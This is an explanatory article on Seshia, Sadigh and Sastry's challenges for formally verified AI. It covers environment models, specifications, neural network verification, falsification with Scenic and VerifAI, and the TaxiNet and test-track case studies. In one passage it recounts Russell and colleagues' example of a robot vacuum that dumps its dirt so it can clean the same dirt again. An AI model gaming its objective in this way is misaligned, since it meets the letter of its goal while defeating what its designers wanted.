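# Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's challenges for formally verified artificial intelligence

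## What is verified AI, and what do its authors say stands in the way?

Verified AI is the goal of building AI systems with strong, ideally provable, assurances of correctness against a mathematical specification. Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry set out the idea in a 2016 paper, written when all three were at the University of California, Berkeley, and revised it several times up to 2022. They come to AI from formal methods, the field of computer science that uses mathematics to specify, design and verify systems. Chip designers routinely use these methods. The paper identifies five obstacles to applying them to AI systems, such as a car that sees through a neural network, and suggests ways to overcome each. People who hope to prove advanced AI safe cite the paper, as do people who think that hope is misplaced.

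### What a verifier does

Formal verification covers every possible run of a program, whereas testing covers only the inputs someone tries. A verifier takes three inputs: a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and the property the system must satisfy, called the specification (Φ). Seshia (2021), in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, writes the question as "Does S || E satisfy φ?", where the two bars mean that the system and environment run together, each reacting to the other. If the answer is yes, no run that the models allow can violate the specification, and some tools also supply a proof. If the answer is no, the verifier usually gives a counterexample, a particular run that violates the specification, which engineers can replay to see what went wrong.

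A "yes" from the verifier is reliable only if the models it used are accurate. If E, the model of the environment, leaves out something that happens in the real world, the proof doesn't show how the system will behave when it happens.

The method has been most successful with device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls a printer or a disk. According to *SLAM and Static Driver Verifier* (2004), Microsoft's researchers began a project in early 2000 to check automatically that a C program correctly uses the interface to an outside library. Their engine became the core of a tool for Windows drivers. According to Microsoft (2016), the tool takes the driver's source code (S), a model of its environment (E) and a set of precise rules for using the operating system's functions (Φ). A rule might forbid a driver to release a lock that it does not hold. The engine replaces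 the C program with a much simpler one whose variables are all true or false, and searches that for a violation. If the violation exists only because of the simplification, the engine adds detail and searches again. Microsoft puts false alarms at under 4% on real drivers.

Much of this success depends on S being a fixed text that the engineers can examine, and on E interacting with S only through a known interface, here a list of function calls. Because the interface is known, the model of E can be crude. Engineers typically use a nondeterministic model, which lists what might happen without assigning probabilities, and they let it include more than could really occur. A driver that behaves properly under everything in the model will also do so under the smaller set of things that Windows actually does, though the check occasionally raises a false alarm. Seshia and Sadigh (2016), in *Towards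 Verified Artificial Intelligence*, name a similar success in hardware, the protocols that keep several processors' copies of the same memory consistent.

### A car that brakes for itself

*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Communications of the ACM, 2022), the fullest version of the paper, uses a car with an automatic emergency braking system as its one running example. The example comes from *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017). A camera films the road ahead, and a deep neural network, the perception component, determines whether each image contains an obstacle. A controller uses the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle to set the brakes and accelerator. The last component is the vehicle itself, which control engineers call the plant. Its motion changes the camera's view, and the loop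 repeats.

All of that is S. The environment E is whatever else can affect the outcome: other vehicles, pedestrians, things lying in the road, and also the person in the driving seat, who may press a pedal at any moment. For Φ, Dreossi and colleagues require that the distance to an obstacle ahead always stay above 5 metres. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about how things change over time, that comes out as

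G<sub>[0,τ]</sub> (dist(vehicle, obstacle) > 5 m)

where G stands for "globally", meaning at every moment from 0 to τ.

The formula contains nothing about the neural network, so a misread image is not in itself a counterexample. If the network fails to detect a parked van 200 metres away but detects it a second later, the distance stays well above 5 metres and Φ holds. A counterexample has to be a whole run in which the network makes a mistake when the car needs to brake, and the distance then falls to 5 metres or less. Taken literally, the formula also forbids queueing at a traffic light, and another driver can violate it by cutting in, whatever the braking system does. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry warn that even this example has many nuances.

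The car is much harder to verify than a printer driver. One colour picture of 1000 by 600 pixels consists of 1.8 million numbers, each with 256 possible values. That makes 256<sup>1,800,000</sup> possible pictures, a figure with more than four million digits, and the camera delivers a stream of them. Dreossi and colleagues use networks with up to 60 million parameters in the example. There is also no list of function calls to define the boundary between the car and its environment. They write that for systems like this "one cannot expect to prove system correctness", so they use falsification, a guided search for counterexamples in simulation.

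Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry use "formal methods" for any technique that involves some aspect of formal specification, verification or synthesis (the automatic construction of a system from its specification). They explicitly include simulation and testing when a formal specification guides them. Hardware engineers set a precedent for this by speaking of "semi-formal" verification, a term they have long used. But the broad usage can mislead an outsider. A report that someone has applied formal methods to a self-driving car may mean that they proved something about every run of a model, or that they searched a simulator for violations and found none before time ran out, which does not prove that there are none.

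### Where the five challenges come from

Seshia and Sadigh say that the challenges "stem directly" from what a verifier requires. It needs S, E and Φ in a form that a computer can reason about, and it needs a procedure that gets from there to an answer in a reasonable time. The later versions add a further need. A verdict of "no" leaves the engineers with a faulty product, so they also want a way of designing systems that will pass. This gives five challenges:

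1. Environment modelling. Every proof is relative to a model of E, yet nobody can list everything that a car may meet in city traffic or say how the people in it will behave.
2. Formal specification. Φ has to be precise mathematics, and for a task such as recognising a pedestrian nobody knows how to write it. Machine learning usually makes do with labelled examples.
3. Modelling systems that learn. S now contains a component with a vast input space and perhaps millions of parameters, and it may go on changing after the engineers have checked it.
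4. Computational engines. Existing solvers cannot cope with the size of such systems or with their mixture of digital, physical and random parts, and most of them return a yes or no where designers often want a number. Choosing good training and test data also falls under this heading.
5. Correct-by-construction design. Engineers would like a design process that itself ensures Φ, and for systems with learned components such processes are in their infancy.

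Microsoft's engineers had to build a verification engine, but they were given a fixed program and a closed interface, and their rules were at least about function calls. Someone verifying the car starts with none of these. A faster solver would not make up for this, because if the environment model E is wrong, the verifier's result is correct only for the wrong environment. In the 2017 revision, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry call correct-by-construction design "perhaps the toughest challenge of all" and say that a full solution would require solving the other four challenges first. They do not think anyone should wait for that, since a system designed with verification in mind may be easier to model and check.

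### An earlier call for verification

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) had already argued for verifying AI systems in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which AI Magazine first printed in 2015. The article drew on a conference held that year and was the basis for an open letter that collected over 8,000 signatures. Verification is one of its four headings for robust AI, along with validity, security and control. Russell and his colleagues define verification by the question "Did I build the system right?" and validity by "Did I build the right system?" They point to seL4, the core of an operating system, which its developers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. They say it should be possible to verify the designs of AI systems too, particularly if engineers build them from components whose separate guarantees combine into a guarantee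 for the whole.

Russell and colleagues also saw the trouble with the environment. Ordinary software is correct or incorrect relative to a fixed and known model of a machine, whereas the designer of a robot knows its surroundings only in part. They suggested that it may be practical to prove less, namely that the system acts correctly given what it knows. A theorem about an AI system, as they put it, has the form: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements ψ. (The letters are a trap. Their ψ is what Seshia's group calls Φ, and their φ is a condition on E.)

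That form leaves two ways for a verified system to go wrong. The assumptions may be false in the real world, or the system may meet its requirements and still do something nobody wanted. In their example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible keeps emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. Verification cannot settle whether ψ was the right requirement, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check it against.

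That article gives verification only a few paragraphs, alongside others on labour markets, law and autonomous weapons. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry added the detail, explaining which inputs to the verifier are hard to produce, why, and what one might try. The earlier article goes further on one subject, systems that modify or improve themselves. There, Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from showing in the obvious way that another system much like it is reliable. The five challenges cover systems that keep learning, but not that problem.

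### From white paper to journal article

The paper began as a white paper for a workshop. Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) invited white papers for a technical meeting on 27 June, the day before a public meeting that the university sponsored jointly with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The university's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists speakers including Jeannette Wing, a formal-methods researcher then at Microsoft, and Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain. Seshia and Sadigh cite Amodei's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which had come out that month. Their own text is dated 26 June 2016 and names only the two of them. Later citations add Sastry.

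The first three challenges have kept their places in the list since 2016. That year, the fourth was generating training data and the fifth was scaling up verification engines. Training data fit poorly in a list meant to follow from a verifier's needs, because a verifier does not use any. It reads more like an opportunity than an obstacle. Formal methods had already proved good at generating tests for circuits and finding security holes, and other researchers had recently shown that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, which suggested generating test images in the same systematic way. The October 2017 revision merged the two items into one challenge, computational engines, and filled the vacant place with correct-by-construction design. The revised list follows much more clearly from the verifier's requirements.

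Another revision came in July 2020, and the slides that Seshia showed in January 2021 have the same five headings as the 2017 text. The slides also date the paper to July 2016, which is common but confusing because the 2016 text does not include correct-by-construction design among its challenges. The journal article followed in July 2022. It attaches three principles to each challenge, fifteen in all, and maps how the principles depend on one another. For example, a car can switch to a trusted fallback when its assumptions fail only if somebody has worked out which assumptions to monitor. Safe learning, in which a controller may adjust itself only within limits that engineers have computed beforehand, moved from engines in the 2017 text to design in the 2022 article.

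The definition of the goal changed too. In the 2016 abstract, Verified AI means systems that are "provably correct" with respect to their requirements. In the journal article and on the project's UC Berkeley website, the goal is "strong, ideally provable, assurances". The new definition is better seen as matching what the body of the 2016 paper already said than as a retreat. Seshia and Sadigh warned there that many of the verification problems are likely to be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case, and that researchers would have to find easier classes of problem or settle for methods that may miss errors or report false ones. In 2017 the authors named autonomous driving as a field in which building a system correct from the start would be "difficult, if not impossible". By 2022 they were writing that there will always be environments for which nobody has a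 proof.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry take most of their examples from cars with some degree of autonomy, because they consider safety concerns more acute there. They believe their ideas apply more widely, and they mention natural language processing as another task that is hard to specify formally, but they do not work through an example of it. They also describe formal methods as one of several approaches to trustworthy AI. A specification for a car can at least start from a distance in metres, which everyone can agree on. The 2024 proposals for guaranteed safe AI apply the same scheme of system, environment and specification to far more general systems, for which nobody has an equally obvious specification Φ.

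## Why is it hard to describe the environment, the specification and the learned component?

A crude nondeterministic model of E is good enough for checking a printer driver, but not a car in traffic. Suppose that E lets every nearby car do anything physically possible. A van in the next lane could then swerve across at any moment, and no braking system could avoid every crash. The verifier would report a counterexample, but the engineers who studied it would find nothing wrong with their own car. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect a purely nondeterministic model to produce so many of these spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

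Forbidding the swerve does not help either, because drivers do sometimes swerve and the proof would not cover those cases. The engineers need a way to state that a swerve is possible but rare.

### Traffic with probabilities

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest mixing two kinds of model. The combined model assigns a probability to an event when someone can reliably estimate how often it happens, and otherwise lists the possibilities. Markov decision processes, a standard tool, already allow this. A variant called the convex Markov decision process replaces an estimated probability with a set of possible values, so that the verifier allows for error in the estimate.

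For anything as varied as traffic, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry prefer probabilistic programs, which make random choices so that every run produces a different scene. Daniel Fremont and colleagues designed a language called Scenic for writing them. *Scenic* (2018) shows three quite different pictures of bumper-to-bumper traffic generated by one program of about 20 lines. The programmer writes down what must be true of a scene, what should usually be true, and how the rest varies. An example program in *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) picks any four-way junction on a map, adds another car travelling at 7 to 10 metres per second, and has the car under test brake when something comes within a distance that varies from 10 to 20 metres. The first version of Scenic described still scenes, and *Scenic* (2020) added the behaviour of the cars and people in them. Engineers can sample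 a Scenic program for test or training images. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) points out that they can also use the program as a precisely defined E.

*VAST* (2026), which describes a toolchain for testing self-driving software, chooses Scenic over the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO, because Scenic is designed around probability distributions. Writing Scenic programs by hand is slow, which *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) gives as a reason for using language models. Chang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash one-paragraph summaries of California collision reports. It wrote each Scenic program in about 30 seconds, and most needed only minor corrections by a person.

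A probabilistic description of the environment can still have the wrong probabilities. In *ScenicProver*, Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025) showed with 99.8% confidence that a simplified braking car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of the cases generated by their Scenic program. In 35% of the program's scenes, conditions are good enough for the assumed accuracy guarantees of the radar and laser sensors to apply. That share would be lower in a rainier place, and the 94.59% would no longer apply.

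People are especially hard to model in such a program. Hand-written models of drivers miss most of the variety in how people drive. Researchers can instead use inverse reinforcement learning, which computes the rewards that would explain a person's recorded driving, but this method can use only the features that a designer included. If those features cover speed and distance but not whether the driver is looking at a phone, more data will not make up for the omission. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose that experts supply the form of the model, that researchers fit it to data beforehand, and that the car keeps correcting it on the road. Seshia and Sadigh report that experiments with people in driving simulators have produced driver models useful for verification and control. The group's website, BerkeleyLearnVerify, also lists a 2016 paper by Sadigh and colleagues on actions that a robot can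 take to learn about a person's internal state.

This remedy looks less finished than Scenic. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry say that high assurance requires guarantees about how accurate the human models are, but they offer none. People in a simulator also know that a crash cannot hurt them, which may change how they behave in the emergencies that matter for Φ.

### Assumptions that the car can check

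A car also meets things that nobody thought to model, and its sensors give only a partial and noisy view of the street. Seshia (2019), in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, distinguishes three degrees of ignorance: not knowing a number, not knowing how something will move, and not knowing that it is there at all. Statistical estimation can supply missing numbers. For the rest, Seshia reverses the usual procedure by having engineers analyse the car and its sensors to work out what would have to be true of the surroundings for Φ to hold. The proof is then conditional on that assumption, in the form that Russell and colleagues described. Ideally the assumption is the weakest one that suffices, because a weaker assumption holds on more roads. The car must also be able to monitor the assumption with its own sensors.

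The following illustration uses round numbers. A car travelling at speed v, whose brakes act after a delay t and then slow it at a steady rate a, needs a stopping distance of

vt + v²/2a

At 20 m/s with a delay of 0.5 s, the car covers 10 m before it starts to slow. If it decelerates at 8 m/s², as it might on a dry road, it needs another 25 m, which makes 35 m. At 4 m/s², on a slippery road, it needs another 50 m, which makes 60 m. Now suppose that its sensors detect a stationary obstacle from 40 m away. The car stops in time on the dry road and hits the obstacle on the slippery one. A proof that it never hits the obstacle therefore holds only under an assumption about grip, namely that the road allows a deceleration of at least 6.7 m/s², and the car must monitor whether that is so. (To keep the 5 m of clearance that Dreossi and colleagues demand, it would need slightly more than 8 m/s².)

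The car also has to detect the poor grip in time. If it does so in advance, it can slow to 16 m/s, from which it can just stop within 40 m. If it detects the poor grip only when it brakes for the obstacle, it hits the obstacle at about 12.6 m/s (45 km/h), even though the monitor has correctly reported that the assumption failed. Seshia therefore requires the assumption to fail well before Φ does.

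In Seshia's example, a car travelling at 20 m/s passes a line of slow vehicles, any of which might pull out. The car can stop in 40 m. Seshia concludes that it is safe as long as the nearest vehicle moves sideways at less than 1 m/s and the next one at less than 0.5 m/s. The others are beyond the car's braking distance. The car rechecks these conditions every few milliseconds. But the example allows 2 seconds for stopping, and steady braking from 20 m/s over 40 m takes 4 seconds. The slow vehicles therefore have twice as long to drift across, so the sideways speed limits are too high. Seshia calls working out such conditions by hand tedious, and this error is a good reason to have an algorithm do it.

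Seshia describes an algorithm from earlier work with Sadigh, Sastry and Wenchao Li. It treats the environment as an opponent that tries to force a violation of Φ, and builds a graph of all the ways the opponent can succeed. It then cuts the graph at least a chosen number of steps before any violation. Each cut link becomes a condition of the form "if the cars are in these positions now, they will not be in those positions next". For a car that must keep another car in sight on a road divided into squares, the algorithm found three such conditions, which give one step of warning. The method does not yet scale to large problems, and it needs a road that engineers can sensibly divide into squares. It also uses a very simple model of the sensors. Seshia thinks sensors are easier to model realistically than environments, because there are far fewer types of sensor.

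### Specifying the car instead of the camera

Nobody can define mathematically which arrays of 1.8 million numbers show a pedestrian. A pedestrian may be a child in a dinosaur costume, or a pair of legs under an umbrella. Replacing the neural network with a hand-written program would not remove the difficulty, because it comes from the task. Seshia and Sadigh propose that "perhaps we should change the problem". Engineers would specify what the whole car must do, in this case keep its distance, and derive from that what the perception component has to get right. On the slippery road described above, the component must detect an obstacle at 60 m, but a mistake about a van 200 m away does no harm.

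Engineers can use the derived constraint to see where mistakes are dangerous. But it doesn't define a pedestrian, so they still need labelled pictures, or a simulator that records what is in each picture, to find out whether the network has made a mistake.

A system-level specification also depends on the sensors. "Stay clear of every object" includes objects that the car cannot detect, so the car cannot check whether it is complying. Seshia replaces it with a property about detected objects over a short period. This replacement is sound only if satisfying it guarantees the original. It does in Seshia's example because the car has a perfect laser scanner that covers the whole scene. If a real sensor missed a person in dark clothes, the car could satisfy the replacement and still hit that person.

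People want a car to do more than avoid collisions, since a parked car also avoids them. Zheng, Baruah and Thompson (2026), in *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, report that experts at a seminar in Japan in March 2026 considered "avoid collisions" far too weak as a requirement. A fuller specification has many parts that conflict with each other.

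True-or-false properties are easy to combine, but they do not measure how badly a car has failed. The costs and rewards used in machine learning do measure this, and they can guide a search. Some temporal logics give a property both a true-or-false value and a score. For example, if the distance must stay above 5 m, a run's score is its smallest distance minus 5, so a closest approach of 7 m scores +2 and one of 4 m scores −1. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest handling conflicting goals with a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority.

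Chang and colleagues, who include Seshia, wrote 19 driving rules for a self-driving car. Some are logical formulas, such as never colliding with a pedestrian or cyclist, and others are quantities to keep low, such as jerky acceleration. They tested the rulebook against people's preferences between pairs of trajectories in 92 driving scenarios, leaving out progress and comfort because the data did not allow them to judge these. The rulebook's rankings matched people's preferences 80.9% of the time, close to the rate of about 84% at which a typical individual agrees with the group. In one scenario where pedestrians came close to the car, the rulebook ranked swerving to give them room higher, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. The exact wording of a rule also affected the results. "Stay on the correct side of the road" can refer to the whole car or only to its centre, and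 switching to the centre changed the rulebook's ranking of 69 pairs.

### Specifications that come from data

Machine-learning engineers often have only labelled examples, not a rule, to specify what a component should do. The examples cover a finite set of inputs, whereas a logical formula covers all of them. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also propose specification mining, which infers a formula from data such as demonstrations of a task. They think that a "likely specification" may be good enough for testing a component, though one inferred from demonstrations will include any bad habits of the demonstrators.

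Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, argues that the data needs a specification of its own. Wing writes the usual verification question as E, M ⊨ P, where M and P are Seshia's S and Φ. For a learned model, it becomes

D, M ⊨ P

where D includes both the data at hand and the data that the model will meet later. Nobody wants to prove P for every conceivable distribution of data, so somebody has to say which ones count. A recruiting tool, for example, should be fair to future applicants who are "similar" to those in its training data, and "similar" then needs a formal definition.

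Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry would write such assumptions into the environment model E and state the specification Φ for the whole system. That works well for a car, whose failures can be measured as distances. It works less well for the recruiting tool, because no collision reveals an unfair decision. Wing's version lets engineers ask about the learned model directly. Both approaches still require someone to justify a description of future conditions. Wing asks how anyone can trust the specification of the data, D, if it rests on the same assumptions as the model. She suggests checking it separately with statistical tools, or starting with a specification small enough to inspect by hand.

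Language models have recently made it much easier to translate English requirements into temporal logic, which is one part of this work. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) describes Req2LTL, a tool that uses GPT-4o. On three academic test sets, it produced exactly the reference formula for 94.5% to 96.7% of the requirements. Those formulas are short and regular, but industrial requirements are messier. For *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) therefore took 15 requirements from existing software documents and had six general-purpose models translate each one five times. They judged all 450 formulas by hand and concluded that the models are accurate enough to be useful in practice without special training. An earlier system that they cite, for a related logic, was right 46.4% of the time after special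 training, while prompting alone reached only 2%. The six models, which include GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, have since been superseded.

Fifteen requirements is a small sample, and the judging took people who can read temporal logic, expertise that companies lack. A proof checker that confirms a proof is valid still cannot confirm that the formula means what the customer meant. Newcomb and Ochoa partly address this by having the models explain each formula in English, so that a non-specialist can compare it with the original. The experts at the seminar in Japan also thought language models were useful for drafting specifications, but warned against mistaking their help for a formal guarantee. They still counted obtaining a complete and precise specification among the main obstacles.

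### Describing the network

The braking example's networks, with up to 60 million parameters, are small by current standards. Newcomb and Ochoa count a language model with 49 billion parameters, about 800 times as many, among the smaller ones they tested. Verification tools can also handle larger networks than before. At the seminar, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University said they can analyse networks of around 100 million parameters, though most of that work concerns image classifiers. That range would include the braking example's networks, and a car's perception component need not be as large as a language model. Even so, the participants considered full verification of realistic perception software out of reach. A network may also go on learning after the engineers have checked it, and the proof then covers only the earlier version.

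One way to handle a network's size is to verify a simpler abstraction of it. If each pixel's brightness lies within a given range, a tool can compute bounds on each neuron's output, layer by layer, and thus on the network's final output. If every output within those bounds is safe, the network is safe. Otherwise, either the network is unsafe or the bounds are too loose. Even a very crude abstraction can help. Dreossi and colleagues compared a perception component that is always right with one that is always wrong, and focused on the situations where the difference determines whether Φ holds.

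Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry would also like learned components to give explanations along with their outputs, ideally in logic. An explanation such as "it misses dark cars seen from the side" would help engineers find faults and describe S more simply. For a proof, the explanation has to match what the network computes, because a plausible but inaccurate one would make S wrong.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry also want engineers to search for a network's errors by varying features of the scene, such as the colour of a car or the time of day. This is more useful than altering a few arbitrary pixels, as many attacks on image classifiers do, in ways that no road would produce. A short list of such scene variables makes up a semantic feature space, which is far smaller than the space of all images. The network accepts only images, however, so engineers need a renderer, a program that turns the variables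 into a picture. If the renderer is differentiable, they can calculate which small change to the scene would make the network's error worse, and search in that direction. Whatever they find or prove is about rendered pictures, and applies to the road only if the renderer is faithful.

### World models that a verifier can handle

A faithful renderer tends to be too complicated to verify. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, address this with a learned world model, which they test on emergency braking. Earlier researchers had trained an image generator (a generative adversarial network) to draw what the camera would see from each position, using random noise to vary the picture, but nobody could tell which real conditions a given range of noise represented. Their model is instead a small network whose inputs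 are the car's state and a few physical quantities, such as lighting, each within a stated range. A proof over those ranges covers every condition in them. The network uses operations that verifiers can bound, and it reproduces unseen frames more faithfully than image generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

They also improved the verifier. It divides the possible starting states into cells, simulates the car from each cell to look for a crash, and tries to prove that the remaining cells are safe. On a greyscale version of the benchmark, which still used the older image generator, the best previous verifier left 38% of the state space undecided, and the new one decides the whole space. On the colour version, which nobody had verified before, it decides over 80% of the space using the new world model. These are strong results, but the percentages don't measure how many states are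 safe, because "decided" includes cells from which the car crashes. The world model also learned from simulated camera images, so the proofs apply to a model of a simulator.

Another approach is to write the world model as a program that people can read. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) does this, arguing that video-generation models miss physical laws even at large scale, whereas a law can be written into a program and checked by a person. This suits cases where the law is known. Participants at the seminar in Japan favoured a related compromise, in which a neural network handles perception and passes its results to an explicit symbolic model that engineers can analyse.

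Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes from a survey of 163 works that accurate predictions alone do not make a world model safe to rely on. An example from Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, shows why. A warehouse delivery robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because no forklift has appeared there in its data. A verifier that relies on the model will approve the route. Delgrange proposes that the verifier also track how reliable the model is in each part of the warehouse, and mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot has seen more of it. This is still a research agenda, and Delgrange notes that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume that the robot has already explored everywhere.

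## Can the checking scale, and can AI systems be built correct from the start?

Even if engineers have accurate models of the car and its surroundings, and a specification they trust, no procedure can determine in every case whether the car meets the specification. A car is a hybrid system, because its speed and position change continuously while its software jumps between modes such as cruising and braking. Even for linear hybrid systems, whose continuous changes follow very simple rules, it is undecidable whether the system can reach a given state. A continuous quantity can store a number with unlimited precision, so a hybrid system with a few such quantities and some switching rules can imitate any computer program. An algorithm that could always determine what these systems can reach would therefore also determine whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936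 that no algorithm can do that.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Turing proved that no single algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it stops. People can still prove things about a particular program, and programmers can make such proofs easy by writing simple code. For example, a loop that counts down from ten to zero obviously stops. Similarly, engineers can give a car a braking rule that is simple enough to analyse.

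Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a different limit, which depends on how much information a system's behaviour contains. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity, and the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a high one. Hasan encodes a single decision by an AI system as a string x, made up of the input, the output and the policy that the output should obey. P(x) is the statement that it does obey. The theorem is that, for any sound proof system and any large enough n, the system cannot prove a statement of the form

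P(x) and K(x) > n

Suppose the system could prove a statement of the form K(x) > n for some huge n. A program could then go through all possible proofs, stop at the first one that proves such a statement, and print its x. The program needs only the rules of the proof system and the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down, so the program is much shorter than n bits. It is therefore a description of x shorter than n bits, which contradicts K(x) > n.

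Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant decision of high complexity does not follow. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that the system cannot prove K(x) > n, and the argument does not depend on P(x). Suppose the policy is that the car must never command a speed above 20 m/s. A verifier can certify every compliant decision by reading the commanded speed, however complex the camera image in the input is. It cannot prove that the image is complex, but the policy does not require that. Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. This may well be a good design, but if the limit were real, it would not help, because some compliant outputs would have no such proof.

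The practical obstacle is the amount of work that checking takes. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest reducing it by searching for failures instead of proving their absence, generating test data under formal constraints, and dividing the system into parts.

### Searching for failures and generating data

Falsification turns verification into an optimisation problem. Let x be a scene, represented as a point in the semantic feature space, and let ρ(x) be the score of the resulting run, which is negative if the run violates Φ. Φ holds in every scene if the lowest possible value of ρ is above zero. A falsifier simulates one scene, computes ρ, and uses the result to choose the next scene, aiming for a lower score. A negative score proves that the system can fail, but the falsifier could still miss a failure however many scenes it simulates.

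The Berkeley group's toolkit for this is VerifAI. It takes scenes from a program in the Scenic language and offers several search methods, including random sampling and the cross-entropy method. The cross-entropy method gradually shifts the program's probabilities towards values that have produced failures.

Training data needs failures, but the scenes also have to be possible, most of them should look like real traffic, and they should vary. Control improvisation expresses these three requirements as conditions on a random generator. A hard constraint defines which items are legal. A soft constraint, such as resembling real traffic, must hold for at least a stated share of the output. A randomness requirement limits how often any one item may appear.

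For example, suppose no item may have a probability above 0.1, and at least 80% of the output must meet the soft constraint. The probabilities add up to 1, so there must be at least 10 legal items. At least 8 of them must meet the soft constraint, because their probabilities must add up to at least 0.8. These numbers are also sufficient, since the generator can give each of the 10 items a probability of 0.1. For real scenes nobody can list the legal items, so the generator has to count and sample them indirectly, which can be very slow. In 2022 Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry still described the theory as in its infancy.

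### An aircraft and a car

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A hand-written controller then steers the aircraft. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. Many test runs started up to 8 m away, so for these the team required the aircraft to come within 1.5 m in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of the 30-second run.

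Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used to train TaxiNet. The team ran more than 4,000 random simulations, varying the aircraft's starting position and angle, the clouds, the rain and the time of day. TaxiNet met the specification in 55% of them and left the runway in 9%. It did badly in the dim light of early morning and at a point where another runway crosses and hides the markings.

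It also did badly on clear afternoons, which was surprising because the pictures were bright. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. They also repeated the failed runs with the true values in place of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the specification every time, so the failures came from the network and not the controller.

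The team retrained the network on the same number of images, now generated by a Scenic program that covered all these conditions, and the success rate rose to 82%. Another version, trained on new images weighted towards the start of the runway and the area around the crossing, reached 86%, and the aircraft left the runway in 0.5% of runs. Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate is "clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system", and note that TaxiNet is a prototype not meant for deployment. The percentages also depend on the Scenic program, which included starts at angles of up to 30 degrees.

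*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* tests whether failures in simulation also happen on a real road. The team built a detailed digital copy of a test track in California and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. The simulations varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2% broke this rule.

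The team then chose seven of the tests and ran them 23 times on the track, using a real car running the open-source driving software Apollo and a dummy on a motorised platform. Setting this up took about eight people half a day. The tests that had failed in simulation failed in 5 of 8 track runs, including one in which the car hit the dummy. The tests that had passed in simulation passed in 14 of 15 track runs. Simulation was therefore a good guide to which tests were worth running on the track.

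The simulation was a much poorer guide to what would happen in a particular run. One test that kept the car 5.85 m from the pedestrian in simulation brought it within 1.94 m on the track. When the team re-simulated four of the track runs using the measured timings, the worst mismatch between the real and simulated paths averaged between 5 and 11, in metres or seconds. With errors that large, a simulated guarantee of 2.5 m means little, and the team concluded that the simulation was too inaccurate to provide guarantees about the real car. Both studies found real failures, but neither proved its system safe.

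### Dividing the system into parts

Engineers usually verify large programs one component at a time. Each component has an assume-guarantee contract, which states what the component guarantees if certain assumptions hold. For the braking car of the earlier example, the camera's contract might be that in daylight it reports any stationary obstacle by the time the car is 40 m away. The brakes' contract might be that, given such a report, a speed of at most 20 m/s and a road that allows a deceleration of 6.7 m/s², the car stops in time. Together, the two contracts give a guarantee for the whole car. Checking components separately can take far less work, because two components with 1,000 states each have up to a million joint states but only 2,000 states to examine separately.

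Nobody can define "obstacle" for an array of pixels, so Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry propose inferring the camera's contract from an analysis of the whole system. They also want contracts that hold with a stated probability, which are harder to combine. A car whose camera and laser scanner each miss one pedestrian in 100 might miss only one in 10,000 if the misses are independent, but it still misses one in 100 if fog makes both sensors miss the same pedestrians.

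### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Checking a neural network on its own is more manageable. In the most common design, each neuron passes on its input if that is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Each neuron therefore has two cases, and for any combination of cases the whole network is a simple linear function. The number of combinations is finite, so the problem is decidable, but a network with only 300 neurons can have 2<sup>300</sup> of them, a number with 91 digits. To avoid checking them all, verifiers compute bounds on the network's output. If the bounds are too loose to settle the question, they split the problem in two, for instance by treating a neuron's two cases separately, and compute tighter bounds for each half.

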